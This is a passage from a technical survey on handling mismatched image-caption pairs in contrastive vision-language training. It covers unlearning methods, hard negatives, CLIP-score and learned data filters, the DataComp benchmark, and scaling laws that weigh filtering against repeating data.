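The methods above all change pretraining, so they don't help someone who already has a trained CLIP model. Noisy Correspondence Unlearning (NCU), introduced by Han and colleagues in 2025, repairs such a model by fine-tuning it on all or part of its original data.

NCU first computes each pair's softmax probability in the batch, averaged over both directions. It then puts a fixed percentage of each batch, the pairs with the lowest values, into a forget set. The usual way to unlearn an example is gradient ascent, which raises its loss. This pushes a beach photo away from its slogan without specifying where it should go, and Han and colleagues argue that the model may then learn other meaningless patterns.

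To give the photo a destination, NCU learns an opposite for every caption. The opposite of "a man swings a tennis racket" should fit a cat photo and a beach photo but not the tennis photo, much as "no man swings a tennis racket" would. NCU adds a few learned vectors, the same for all captions, to the caption's words and passes the result through the text encoder. For two epochs, it trains with three requirements, using only pairs outside the forget set:

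1. The similarity of a caption to its own opposite must lie between two negative bounds. Pushing them as far apart as possible would also move the opposite away from the other photos, which it should fit.
2. Caption A must be as similar to the opposite of caption B as caption B is to the opposite of caption A. This narrows down where the opposites can lie.
3. The opposite must match every image in the batch except the caption's own. A sigmoid loss like SigLIP's, with the labels reversed, enforces this.

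The next eight epochs train CLIP itself. The targets come from optimal transport, the method that Norton uses to match clips with sentences. Each photo has an equal share to distribute among the captions, and the cost of a match is one minus its similarity. NCU adds a column for the opposite of each photo's own caption and blocks certain cells:

| | Tennis caption | Cat caption | "share some with your friends!" | Opposite of own caption |
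|---|---|---|---|---|
| tennis photo | open | open | open | blocked |
| cat photo | open | open | open | blocked |
| beach photo (forget set) | open | open | blocked | open |

The beach photo can't be matched to its slogan, while part of the tennis photo's share can go to any other caption that fits. NCU then mixes this solution with a fixed target, which is 1 for the found caption in a trusted pair and 1 for the opposite in a forgotten pair.

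The fixed target probably causes most of the unlearning. The constraints give all $N+1$ columns the same total, so the column of opposites can hold only $1/(N+1)$ of the overall total. If a tenth of a batch of 2,048 is in the forget set, about 205 photos have to split that column, and each can place only about 0.5% of its share there. The rest has to go to other captions in the batch, even if none of them fits.

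### What the repair gains and costs

NCU raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 2.8 to 4.1 points in all five combinations of dataset and image encoder that Han and colleagues tried. They also compare it with SoftCLIP, as an example of robust pretraining, and report leads of 1.1 to 2.3 points. But their SoftCLIP figures are the same as those in SoftCLIP's own paper, where the CLIP baselines were different. Putting each method next to its own baseline changes the picture:

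| Data and image encoder | CLIP → SoftCLIP | CLIP → NCU |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, ViT-B/32 | 11.9 → 13.3 (+1.4) | 11.8 → 14.6 (+2.8) |
| Conceptual Captions, ViT-B/16 | 16.9 → 18.9 (+2.0) | 16.0 → 20.0 (+4.0) |
| CC12M, ViT-B/32 | 31.5 → 34.4 (+2.9) | 33.8 → 36.7 (+2.9) |
| CC12M, ViT-B/16 | 36.8 → 42.1 (+5.3) | 40.6 → 43.4 (+2.8) |

NCU gains twice as much as SoftCLIP on the smaller dataset. On CC12M, the two gain equally with one encoder, and SoftCLIP gains more with the other. NCU's final scores on CC12M are higher because it started from a better model.

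The ten extra epochs might explain some of NCU's gain, and the comparison doesn't include a CLIP model that was simply trained for longer. The closest available comparison is gradient ascent on the forget set combined with label smoothing on the rest, which gained only 0.3 to 1.3 points, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

NCU needs ten epochs, compared with 32 for training SoftCLIP from scratch. This saves training for someone who already has a trained model, but anyone starting from nothing would have to run ordinary pretraining first and then the repair. Half a million of the three million original pairs were enough for a clear improvement, which matters if most of a model's training data is private.

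NCU uses the model it is repairing to select which pairs to forget. Like any method that uses a model to filter its own training data, it misses mismatched pairs that the model has memorised, because they look clean. NCU also forgets a fixed percentage of pairs in every batch, even when the batch has no mismatches.

### Do false negatives matter as much?

Han and colleagues also tested NCU's two corrections separately. With ViT-B/16 on Conceptual Captions, ordinary CLIP reached 16.0% accuracy. Correcting only false negatives raised it to 17.7%, correcting only false positives to 19.2%, and correcting both to 20.0%. They conclude that false positives do more harm. However, they used batches of 2,048 pairs, and the original CLIP was trained with batches sixteen times as large. Batches of that size would have sixteen times as many false negatives per caption but the same share of false positives,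 so false negatives might do more harm there.

Many researchers make the contrastive task harder by adding hard negatives, which are wrong captions that resemble the right one. This strengthens the push on similar captions, which soft targets weaken. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, made artificial hard negatives by combining or slightly altering caption vectors from the batch, and did the same with image vectors.

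Some of the recipes for artificial negatives mixed in the correct caption, which in effect creates false negatives. On a 1.7-million-pair version of Conceptual Captions, plain CLIP scored 10.4% on ImageNet. Using six recipes together lowered this to 8.7%, while using only the two that never use the correct caption gave 10.0%. This is consistent with false negatives doing harm, but one of the four removed recipes also produced mostly negatives that were too easy to be useful, so false negatives may not explain the whole difference.

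The final method, SNAP, uses the two safe recipes and fixes the temperature at 0.07. It raised accuracy to 11.0%, compared with 10.1% when the temperature was fixed without the artificial negatives. On CC12M, SNAP raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 34.6% to 35.3% and increased training time by about 9%.

SNAP builds its negatives from the 256 most similar captions in a batch of 4,096 and excludes only the photo's own. Any other caption that fits the photo would probably be among those 256. If there were many, the added negatives should have made the model worse. The model instead improved slightly, which is indirect evidence that most of the similar captions in web batches of this size don't fit the photo, as Gao, Kumar and colleagues supposed when they contrasted web captions with radiology reports. This evidence is weak because the gains on CC12M come from single training runs and a few fitting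 captions among 256 would have little influence.

### Beyond tens of millions of pairs

The largest of these experiments used 30 million pairs from LAION-400M, while CLIP's original training set was more than thirteen times as large. When both models were trained on those 30 million pairs, ALIP beat CLIP in linear probes on 24 of 27 datasets, but that result includes the effect of ALIP's generated captions.

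Within the tested range, the methods' gains changed differently with scale. SoftCLIP kept a clear lead over CLIP on random subsets of its Flickr data from 2.5 to 15 million pairs. NCU's retrieval gain shrank as the data grew: with ViT-B/32, average recall on Flickr30K rose by 7.7 points for a model trained on Conceptual Captions but by only 1.1 for one trained on CC12M. Random mismatches should also matter less with more data, while larger batches contain more false negatives. At full scale, the best reason to use soft targets may therefore be to handle false negatives, although these were the less important of the two errors in Han and colleagues' test.

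The extra computation is less of an obstacle for some methods than for others. Yang and colleagues call momentum methods infeasible for large-scale training because of the added computation and memory. That seems too strong, since the momentum copy of the model only makes predictions and never computes gradients, which takes more computation. Their own method, ALIP, needs 40% more computation than CLIP with a small image encoder and about 7% more with a large one, not counting the captions. SoftCLIP has to run a detector on every image beforehand. NCU's transport problem grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 32,768 would have 256 times as many cells as the batches in the paper, and the solver has to go over all of them repeatedly.

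## Filtering the dataset with a trained model

Filtering uses a trained model to remove doubtful pairs before the new model's training starts, whereas soft targets and weights leave them in the dataset. Filtering suits very large datasets because the trained model needs only one pass over the data.

### Filtering by CLIP score

A pair's CLIP score is the cosine similarity that a trained CLIP model gives to its image and text. Filtering by CLIP score has four steps:

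1. Collect a large pool of image-text pairs from the web.
2. Run each image and text through the trained model's encoders and compute their similarity.
3. Keep the pairs above a threshold. This can be a fixed value, such as LAION's 0.28, or whatever value keeps a chosen share of the pool.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the pairs that remain.

The trained model is the teacher, and the new model is the student. A beach photo captioned "share some with your friends!" might score 0.10 and be dropped, while the same photo captioned "waves on an empty beach" might score 0.30 and be kept. The filter scores each pair independently, so the work is easy to split across many machines.

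*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) measures what such a filter contributes. It reverses the usual machine-learning benchmark by fixing the model, the training code and the amount of computation, and letting competitors choose the data. They select part of a common pool, train a CLIP model on it, and test the model zero-shot on 38 classification and retrieval tasks.

The pool, CommonPool, contains 12.8 billion images with their alt-text from Common Crawl. The team attempted to download about 40 billion pairs and obtained 16.8 billion. They removed unsafe content (19% of the pairs) and near-copies of test images, but did not filter out mismatches. Random subsets of this pool make up the smaller scales:

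| Scale | Pairs in the pool | Image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 12.8 million | ViT-B/32 |
| Medium | 128 million | ViT-B/32 |
| Large | 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 |
| Extra large | 12.8 billion | ViT-L/14 |

A training run takes about 4 GPU-hours at the small scale and 40,000 at the largest. The number of training examples, counting repeats, always equals the size of the pool. Training on the whole pool therefore uses each pair once, while training on 30% of it uses each pair about three times. The benchmark tests whether repeating good pairs is better than adding new but worse ones.

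| Training set | Medium: ImageNet | Medium: 38-task average | Extra large: ImageNet | Extra large: 38-task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 17.6 | 25.8 | 72.3 | 62.1 |
| Simple rules (English, caption length, image size) | 22.6 | 28.5 | – | – |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 27.3 | 32.8 | 76.4 | 65.0 |
| Top 30%, if the image also resembles ImageNet | 29.7 | 32.8 | 79.2 | 66.3 |

The best 30% of the pool trained a better model than the whole pool at every scale. Random subsets never did better than larger random subsets, so the smaller size does not explain the gain. Keeping about 30% worked best in these tests, but the best share depends on how long the model trains.

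Removing mismatches explains only part of the improvement. At the medium scale, the simple rules produced about half of the gain on ImageNet without comparing image and text. Filtering by CLIP score probably removes some of the same pairs, since OpenAI's CLIP works well in only a few languages and would tend to give captions in other languages low scores. The filter in the last row also favours images that resemble ImageNet's training set, so its high ImageNet accuracy comes partly from choosing data to suit that test.

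The 1.4 billion pairs behind the last row form a dataset called DataComp-1B. The model trained on it scored 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for a model of the same size that OpenAI had trained on its own data with the same amount of computation. The CLIP scores used for filtering came from an OpenAI model of that size, so the new model was more accurate than the one used to filter its data.

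### A better model can be a worse filter

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, found that a better CLIP model is not necessarily a better filter, so repeatedly filtering a dataset and training the next filter on the result does not work in general. They used various CLIP models to filter DataComp's medium pool and trained a standard student on each selection. The filters' ImageNet accuracy did not predict the students' accuracy. One filter with 30% lower ImageNet performance than OpenAI's models worked as well as they did.

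Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, give figures for three teachers, including a public filter that Fang and colleagues had trained. In this comparison, the order is exactly reversed. For each teacher, the table uses the share of the medium pool that worked best:

| Teacher | Teacher's own ImageNet accuracy | Student's ImageNet accuracy | Student's 38-task average |
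|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 75 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 63 | 27.6 | 33.2 |
| Public filter by Fang and colleagues | 45 | 30.2 | 33.8 |

According to Fang and colleagues, the quality of the filter's training data matters more. They began with 10 million pairs from CC12M, which its makers had already filtered, and replaced a growing share with raw pairs from CommonPool. They trained a filter on each mixture, used it to select pairs from a separate pool of 128 million, and trained a student on the selection.

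As the share of raw data grew, the filters' own ImageNet accuracy fell steadily, but the accuracy of models trained on the data they selected dropped as soon as the mixture contained even a small amount of raw data. A filter trained on CC12M alone led to a model with 28.9% accuracy, while filters trained on mixtures with raw data were only slightly better than no filtering, which gives 17.6%.

Mismatched captions may not be the only cause of this drop. Raw CommonPool also contains captions in other languages, tiny images and captions of one or two words, all of which are rarer in CC12M.

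The type of filter matters too. Filtering with a classifier trained to distinguish CC12M images from raw web images gave a student accuracy of at most 21.8%, although the classifier used the same good data. It checks whether an image resembles the good data, while CLIP measures how well the image and text match.

For their best filter, Fang and colleagues trained OpenAI's ViT-B/32 further on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then fine-tuned it on MS-COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet. They kept the 15% of CommonPool pairs that this filter scored highest, which gave DFN-2B, a dataset of about two billion pairs. At the largest DataComp scale, a model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4% on ImageNet and 66.9% on average across the evaluation tasks, compared with 79.2% and 66.3% for a model trained on DataComp-1B.

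Much of the ImageNet gain comes from fine-tuning the filter. At the large scale, this raised the student's ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, but its average score only from 55.0% to 56.0%. The filter had learned from ImageNet's training images, so it probably favours pairs that resemble them.

The verified pairs were more useful for training the filter than for training the student. Adding all 357 million of them to DFN-2B raised the average only from 66.9% to 67.0%. Training the filter takes less than a fiftieth of the compute needed to train the final model.

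### Generic captions and printed text

A caption can get a high CLIP score without describing its image. Wang and colleagues found that captions containing words such as "image" or "photo" score well with almost any picture. Plain pictures can also score well with generic words, as when a simple machine part on a white background is matched with "white", "empty" and "circle". Conversely, a detailed caption that fits its photo can still get a modest score.

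Their correction, s-CLIPLoss, compares a pair's similarity with the similarities of its image and its caption to other items:

$$\text{s-CLIPLoss}_i = -s_{ii} + \frac{\tau}{2}\left[\log\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau} + \log\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}\right]$$

This is the teacher's InfoNCE loss on the pair, multiplied by the temperature. Lower values are better. Wang and colleagues average it over ten random batches from the pool.

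Suppose the caption "photo" has a similarity of 0.28 to its own picture and 0.22 to every other picture in a batch of 32,768. A caption about sheep above a harbour has a similarity of 0.26 to its own picture and 0.05 to every other. The CLIP score ranks the "photo" pair higher. With $\tau$ = 0.01, the text-to-image softmax gives the "photo" pair a probability of 0.012 and the sheep pair a probability of almost 1. If we use only this direction, the losses multiplied by $\tau$ are 0.044 and practically 0, so ranking by loss puts the sheep pair first.

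Like the methods that detect mismatches by loss, s-CLIPLoss gives a low rank to captions that are correct but generic. This may be right for filtering, since a model trained on the filtered data learns less from such captions.

The correction raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.4% to 27.9% and the average from 32.2% to 32.9% with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the teacher and 30% of the pool kept. It also improved results with the other two teachers, and it needs almost no extra computation.

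The correction does not deal with text printed inside the image. CLIP can read to some extent, so it gives a high score to a picture of a banner with the words "summer sale" and the caption "summer sale". This pair could teach a student to read but not to recognise objects. T-MARS, a filter from 2023, locates printed text with a separate detector and drops pairs in which that text is the only link between image and caption. In Wang and colleagues' rerun on the medium pool, T-MARS reached 30.8% on ImageNet and 34.1% on average, improving on the CLIP score by more than s-CLIPLoss did.

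A single score also doesn't show which part of a caption is wrong. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) therefore substitutes individual phrases in a caption and uses the results to decide which pairs to keep. This comes closer to addressing partly wrong captions, such as one that correctly mentions a cat but misstates its colour.

### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

*LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter that adds evidence from similar pairs. In one of the paper's examples, a photo of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". The filter finds the photos most similar to this one and checks whether their captions resemble the given caption. They do not, because they are about trains. The filter also finds the captions most similar to the given one and checks whether their images resemble the photo. These images show planes, so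 they do not resemble it either.

Write $d$ for cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity. For an image $x$ with caption $y$, the suspicion score is

$$d(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,d(y,y_j) + \frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w'_j\,d(x,x'_j)$$

The $y_j$ are the captions of the $k$ nearest images, and the $x'_j$ are the images of the $k$ nearest captions. The weights are lower for distant neighbours and for neighbours whose own image and text match poorly. If $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are zero, only the CLIP score remains. Zhao and colleagues' geometrical check uses similar evidence during training, while LEMON uses a model that is already trained.

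Zhang and colleagues also ran the harder test that most work on noisy correspondence lacks. Besides random wrong captions, they used captions of other photos with the same kind of object, and captions that share a noun with the correct one. The table gives the probability that a mismatched MS-COCO pair looks more suspicious than a matched one, with 40% of captions replaced:

| Detector | Random caption | Same kind of object | Shared noun |
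|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 99.5 | 93.8 | 92.1 |
| LEMON, fixed settings | 99.5 | 92.0 | 90.4 |
| LEMON, tuned settings | 99.6 | 95.6 | 92.9 |

Random replacements are almost trivial for a trained CLIP model to detect, but related captions are clearly harder. LEMON's advantage on related captions depends on tuning, which takes a few hundred pairs with known labels. With fixed settings, LEMON did worse than the plain CLIP score.

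LEMON was better than the CLIP score at finding real errors, using settings tuned on artificial errors in the same datasets. Zhang and colleagues hand-checked the 200 pairs each method ranked most likely to be mislabelled, without knowing which method had chosen them. In Flickr30K, 41.0% of the pairs LEMON chose were mislabelled, compared with 32.5% of those with the lowest CLIP scores. In MS-COCO, the figures were 25.5% and 19.5%. Most of the captions checked were therefore correct, but these datasets contain few errors, so precision should be higher on raw web data.

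Filtering DataComp's small pool with LEMON gave a 38-task average of 16.8%, compared with 16.0% for filtering the same pool by CLIP score. In another test, the team trained CLIP on the 2.9 million pairs still available from Conceptual Captions, then used it to select the best million, either with LEMON or by CLIP score. LEMON's selection produced a slightly better model than the CLIP score's, but the full dataset produced a better model than either. Conceptual Captions had already been heavily filtered, so removing two thirds of it presumably discarded many good pairs.

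### The best results on DataComp

DataComp's medium scale allows the widest comparison. Wang and colleagues give these results for the full pool:

| Filter | ImageNet | 38-task average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 25.8 |
| CLIP score | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| T-MARS | 33.0 | 36.1 |
| DFN | 37.1 | 37.3 |
| DFN and HYPE | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| DFN, HYPE and Wang and colleagues' selection | 38.2 | 38.8 |

DFN is the filter trained on verified captions. HYPE uses another kind of embedding to remove vague images and texts. The combinations merge the filters' separate selections, so a pair that several filters chose appears more than once.

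Wang and colleagues' own selection combines s-CLIPLoss with a second score, NormSim, which favours images that resemble the training images of 24 of the test tasks. Like the ImageNet-based filters, this selection partly fits the data to the benchmark. On their slightly reduced pool, it averaged 35.0%, compared with 34.1% for a version that uses no images from those tasks.

More recent filters have not made a comparable improvement over DFN. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) introduced *UniFilter*, a quality classifier. Keeping its top 30% of the medium pool gave the best average among the single filters in that paper, but that average was comparable with DFN's. At the small scale, *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) ranked pairs by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and did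 not beat the CLIP score. The top-30% rule of 2023 is still a standard baseline. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) compares it with filters that an AI agent writes and revises after seeing each student's results.

Small differences between papers' results mean little because CommonPool is a list of web addresses, many of which no longer work. Of the small pool's 12.8 million pairs, Zhang and colleagues could reach 9.96 million in November 2024, and the 2026 study of AI agents recovered 8.77 million. When Wang and colleagues reran DFN on the 110 million medium-scale pairs they could download, its average was 35.4% instead of 37.3%. That drop is larger than the difference between DFN and the best combination in the table, so filters can be compared reliably only when they are tested on the same surviving pairs.

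### Why filtering can beat perfect error detection

In the linear model of random mismatches, the error without filtering grows as 1/η. The main theorem of Pareek and colleagues gives the error when a teacher filters the data first:

1. Train a teacher on the first half of the $n$ pairs.
2. Score each pair in the second half by the dot product of the teacher's two vectors, and keep those above a threshold $\theta$.
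3. Train a student on the pairs that remain.

The teacher gets no outside data. Splitting the pairs means that it never scores a pair it has trained on, which simplifies the proof.

With the best threshold, the student's error is at most the smaller of two terms, up to factors that depend on the noise in images and texts:

$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,d}{\eta\,n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{r^3 d}{n}}$$

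Here $r$ is the number of latent variables and $d$ is the larger data dimension. The first term scales as $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$, the same rate as if all the mismatched pairs had been removed, leaving $\eta n$ correct ones. The second scales as $1/\sqrt n$ and does not depend on $\eta$. The two are equal at $\eta = 1/r^2$; the first applies above that value and the second below it. For $r = 16$, this threshold is a clean fraction of about 0.4%.

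Surprisingly, the error can stop depending on η, which is better than perfect detection of wrong pairs would achieve. This happens because some mismatched pairs are partly right by accident. For example, a photo of a large black cat might be paired with a caption from another page, "a large black dog", which gets the animal wrong but the size and colour right. In unfiltered data, pairs that disagree equally strongly, such as the same photo with "a small white dog", cancel out these agreements. A filter that keeps high-scoring pairs removes the disagreements and leaves the agreements, which still help the student learn how size and colour appear in images and texts.

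The score makes this precise. A good teacher scores a pair roughly by $z\cdot\tilde z$, the dot product of its image and text latent variables. For a clean pair, this is a sum of $r$ squares and averages $r$. For a mismatched pair, it averages zero, but individual scores vary by about $\sqrt r$ in either direction. If $m$ is the mean score of the kept pairs and $P$ the share of pairs kept, the signal has strength $m/r$, and random fluctuations have a size of about $\sqrt{d/(nP)}$. The error is therefore proportional to

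$$\frac{r}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{nP}}$$

Without filtering, $m$ = η$r$ and $P$ = 1, which gives the earlier error of 1/(η√n). A threshold of $r/2$ keeps at least half of the clean pairs and makes $m$ at least $r/2$, which gives the first term of the theorem. A threshold of zero keeps about half of the mismatched pairs, all with positive scores. Neither $m$ nor $P$ then falls to zero as η shrinks, which gives the second term. (The paper's main text prints $m$ with the clean and mismatched shares from before filtering, although filtering changes them, but the two bounds hold either way.)

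Here is a rough calculation for $r$ = 16 with little noise, an ideal teacher and bell-shaped scores. Each entry compares the error with that of a completely clean dataset of the original size:

| Clean fraction η | No filter | Exactly the wrong pairs removed | Threshold 8 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 32 | 11 | 7.0 |

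At η = 0.1, the strict filter does about as well as perfect detection. The lenient filter is already better than the strict one at η = 0.01, and far better at 0.001. The switch happens at a higher η than the theory predicts because 1/r² comes from comparing upper bounds on the errors, not the errors themselves.

Clean pairs are still necessary under the theorem, because the teacher has to find the right directions in the unfiltered half, which takes at least on the order of $d/\eta^2$ pairs. In Pareek and colleagues' test on artificial data, as $\eta$ fell, the filtered error first grew as $1/\sqrt{\eta}$, then levelled off, and rose again when $\eta$ became too small for the teacher to learn. The theorem also gives no method for finding the best threshold, which depends on $n$ and $\eta$.

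The result also depends on mismatches being random. If the teacher has learned a recurring slogan as a description of beaches, it gives high scores to beach images paired with that slogan. The filter keeps these pairs, so they make up a larger share of the filtered dataset, and the student learns the same error from them.

### Does the teacher need clean data?

The theorem's teacher learns from the same noisy data that it filters. Fang and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a filter on a little raw data ruins it. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) tested the theorem's approach on real pairs in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*. They trained a model on the 11.49 million available pairs in DataComp's small pool and used it to select the best 30%. They then trained a second model on that selection, used it to choose the data for a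 third, and so on. Each model was trained from scratch on 12.8 million examples.

| Model | Filter for its training data | 38-task average |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 13.5 |
| Second | First model | 14.6 |
| Third | Second model | 15.4 |
| Fourth | Third model | 15.6 |
| Comparison | OpenAI's CLIP | 15.8 |

After three rounds, filtering with teachers trained only on the noisy pool gave nearly all the benefit of filtering with OpenAI's CLIP. But training a new model from scratch each time wasted compute. A single model trained on the unfiltered pool for as long as the four models combined reached 18.4%.

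Nicolicioiu and colleagues therefore developed Self-Filtering, in which a single model trains continuously and scores the whole pool after every 12.8 million examples. The top 30% get double weight in the next round. The rest stay in the mixture because a hard but correct pair may score poorly early in training and better later. After eight rounds, ImageNet accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 9.0% for equally long training without filtering. The 38-task average rose only from 19.0% to 19.2%, with a spread of about one point.

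A new model trained from the start on the final mixture did slightly better, with 9.9% on ImageNet. The same kind of mixture chosen by OpenAI's CLIP gave 9.8%. A teacher that had seen about 100 million examples thus matched CLIP, which had seen about 13 billion, but both mixtures beat training on the whole pool by less than one percentage point. These comparisons also leave out the time needed to score the pool.

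These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare their filter with OpenAI's CLIP. The filter trained on verified captions beats CLIP by 4.5 points on average at the medium scale, so a noisy teacher can match CLIP and still be worse than that filter. Fang and colleagues' contaminated filters were also slightly better than no filter.

Fang and colleagues compared models trained on different datasets and found that the model with higher ImageNet accuracy was often not the better filter. Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared checkpoints from one training run and found that ImageNet accuracy and filtering performance rose together. They cite a similar correlation that Evans and colleagues found in 2024 among five models trained on data from the same source. More training seems to improve a filter if the data stay the same, but it does not make up for worse data.

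An experiment by Zhang and colleagues with chest X-rays shows both effects. They replaced 40% of the reports with reports of other patients with the same disease label and tried to detect the replacements by CLIP score. The figures are again the probability that a mismatched pair looks more suspicious than a matched one:

| Teacher's training data | Detection |
|---|---|
| Other biomedical images and texts | 64.1 |
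| Chest X-rays, with the 40% wrong reports | 76.5 |
| Chest X-rays, with the correct reports | 88.4 |

Training on relevant but noisy data worked better than training on unrelated biomedical data, but clean, relevant data worked much better than either.

Pareek and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues' mixing experiment as evidence for their theorem, because the student's accuracy fell more slowly than the filter's as the share of raw data grew. However, the experiment changed only the filter's training data and kept the pool it selected from the same, whereas η in the theorem applies to both. It is therefore not surprising that the student's accuracy fell more slowly.

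The sudden drop when a small share of the data is raw is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Random mismatches only weaken the teacher's signal, so replacing a tenth of 10 million pairs should hardly change how it ranks the rest. The filter probably learned a systematic error from the raw data, such as giving high scores to common but uninformative captions. If so, a teacher trained on a noisy pool would make the same error, and more data would not fix it.

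A good filter can be trained on a moderate amount of public data. Fang and colleagues trained one on about 30 million pairs from three public datasets. At the medium scale, models trained on the data it selected averaged 34.9%, compared with 33.8% when OpenAI's model of the same size did the filtering. Their filter also had a small lead at the large scale. Two of the three datasets, CC12M and Conceptual Captions, come from the web and had only gone through automatic filters, so the filter's training data was much cleaner than raw alt-text but not free of errors.

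## How much noise to leave in as data and compute grow

A strict filter leaves few pairs, so a long training run has to repeat them many times. Whether this repetition works better than training on more but noisier pairs depends on the length of the run, the size of the model and which tests matter.

### ALIGN's exchange rate

Google's ALIGN is the best-known case for leaving noise in. In *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected English alt-text using the Conceptual Captions method but skipped most of the cleaning, which gave them 1.8 billion pairs, compared with 3.3 million in Conceptual Captions. Their model reached 76.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for CLIP, and they concluded that scale can make up for noise.

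The few remaining filters never compared an image with its text. They removed small or very elongated images, captions shorter than three words or longer than twenty, captions with very rare words, and any text, such as "1920x1080", that appeared with more than ten images. The last rule may matter most because it deletes many recurring slogans, leaving mismatches that are closer to random and that more data can outweigh.

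To compare quality with quantity, the team trained the same architecture on several datasets. The table shows retrieval on MS-COCO without fine-tuning, and how often the most similar ImageNet training photo belongs to the right class:

| Training data | Image-to-caption R@1 | Caption-to-image R@1 | ImageNet nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, 3 million | 18.9 | 15.5 | 48.7 |
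| ALIGN, 3 million | 8.1 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| ALIGN, 6 million | 15.8 | 11.9 | 47.9 |
| ALIGN, 12 million | 23.8 | 17.5 | 51.4 |
| ALIGN, 180 million | 52.0 | 39.2 | 68.8 |
| ALIGN, 1.8 billion | 55.4 | 41.7 | 69.3 |

At equal size, the cleaned data gave far better results, but four times as many noisy pairs gave better results than the cleaned data on every test. Interpolating between the rows gives a break-even point of 2.3 to 3.1 noisy pairs per cleaned pair. If mismatches were the only difference, ALIGN's clean fraction would be about 60% of that of Conceptual Captions, by the rule that $n$ pairs are worth $\eta^2 n$ clean ones. This is only a rough estimate because the captions also differ in style.

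Using three noisy pairs in place of one clean pair is worthwhile, because the Conceptual Captions pipeline rejected about 500 candidates for every pair it kept. But this rejection rate also makes the pipeline an unusually strict filter to compare against. The experiment doesn't show that ALIGN's data would beat a moderate selection from the same pool, such as the top 30% by CLIP score, a cutoff that later worked well in DataComp.

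The last two rows show diminishing returns. Ten times as much data added 3.4 points to image-to-caption R@1 but only half a point on ImageNet. A smaller model gained less than one point on each of the three tests, so a model must also be large enough to benefit from extra noisy data.

### What a repeated pair is worth

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how filtering and repetition interact. They used DataComp's medium pool of 128 million pairs and trained models on 32 million to 640 million examples, counting repeats. One filter used LAION's rule of keeping pairs with a CLIP score above 0.28, which left about a tenth of the pool.

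When training lasted for 128 million examples, training on the pairs this filter kept beat training on the raw pool by 7.5 points on average over 18 tasks. After about 450 million examples, the raw pool was ahead. By then the model trained on filtered pairs had seen each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the model trained on the raw pool.

To predict such reversals, the team extended an ordinary scaling law, $y = an^b + d$. Here $y$ is the model's error, $n$ is the number of examples seen, and $d$ is the error that no amount of data removes. The exponent $b$ is negative, and better data have a more negative $b$. Goyal and colleagues assume that $b$ shrinks towards zero with every pass over the same pairs. On pass $k$ it is

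$$b_k = b\left(\tfrac12\right)^{(k-1)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a half-life, measured in passes. After $k$ passes over $N$ pairs, the error is

$$y_k = a\,N^{b_1}\prod_{j=2}^{k}\left(\frac{j}{j-1}\right)^{b_j} + d$$

Each factor in the product is the improvement from one more pass. The second pass doubles the number of examples seen, the third multiplies it by 1.5, and so on, but each increase helps less because $b_j$ gets closer to zero with each pass.

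The team used T-MARS, a filter that ignores printed text, to score the pool, then sorted it into tenths by score and fitted the law to each of the best four. The exponent ranged from −0.18 for the best tenth to −0.10 for the fourth-best. After four passes over the best tenth, another pass over it helped less than a first pass over the fourth-best.

Combining $p$ equally large groups averages their exponents and, according to the theory, multiplies the half-life by $p$. The half-life grows because, in contrastive training, the model also learns from the combinations of images and captions. Doubling the number of pairs quadruples the possible combinations, so the model takes more passes to exhaust them.

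Here is an example with a pool of 100 million pairs. The best tenth has an exponent of −0.18, and the next two have invented exponents of −0.15 and −0.12. The half-life is four passes for a single tenth, so it is eight for two and twelve for three. With $a$ = 1, $d$ = 0 and $n$ in millions, three passes over the best 10 million pairs give an error of $10^{-0.18}\times 2^{-0.151}\times 1.5^{-0.127}$ = 0.565. The other cells follow in the same way:

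| Examples seen | Best 10 million | Best 20 million | Best 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | **0.565** | 0.574 | 0.600 |
| 120 million | 0.513 | **0.478** | 0.497 |
| 600 million | 0.509 | 0.438 | **0.430** |

The strictest filter gives the best results in the shortest training run. But results hardly improve between 120 million and 600 million examples, because by 120 million the model has already made twelve passes over the 10 million pairs that the filter keeps.

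The fitted law gave the same pattern for real data. It predicted that ImageNet performance would be highest with the best tenth of the data for runs of up to 100 million examples, the best fifth up to about 350 million, and the best 30% beyond that. Training runs at 32 million and 640 million examples matched these predictions.

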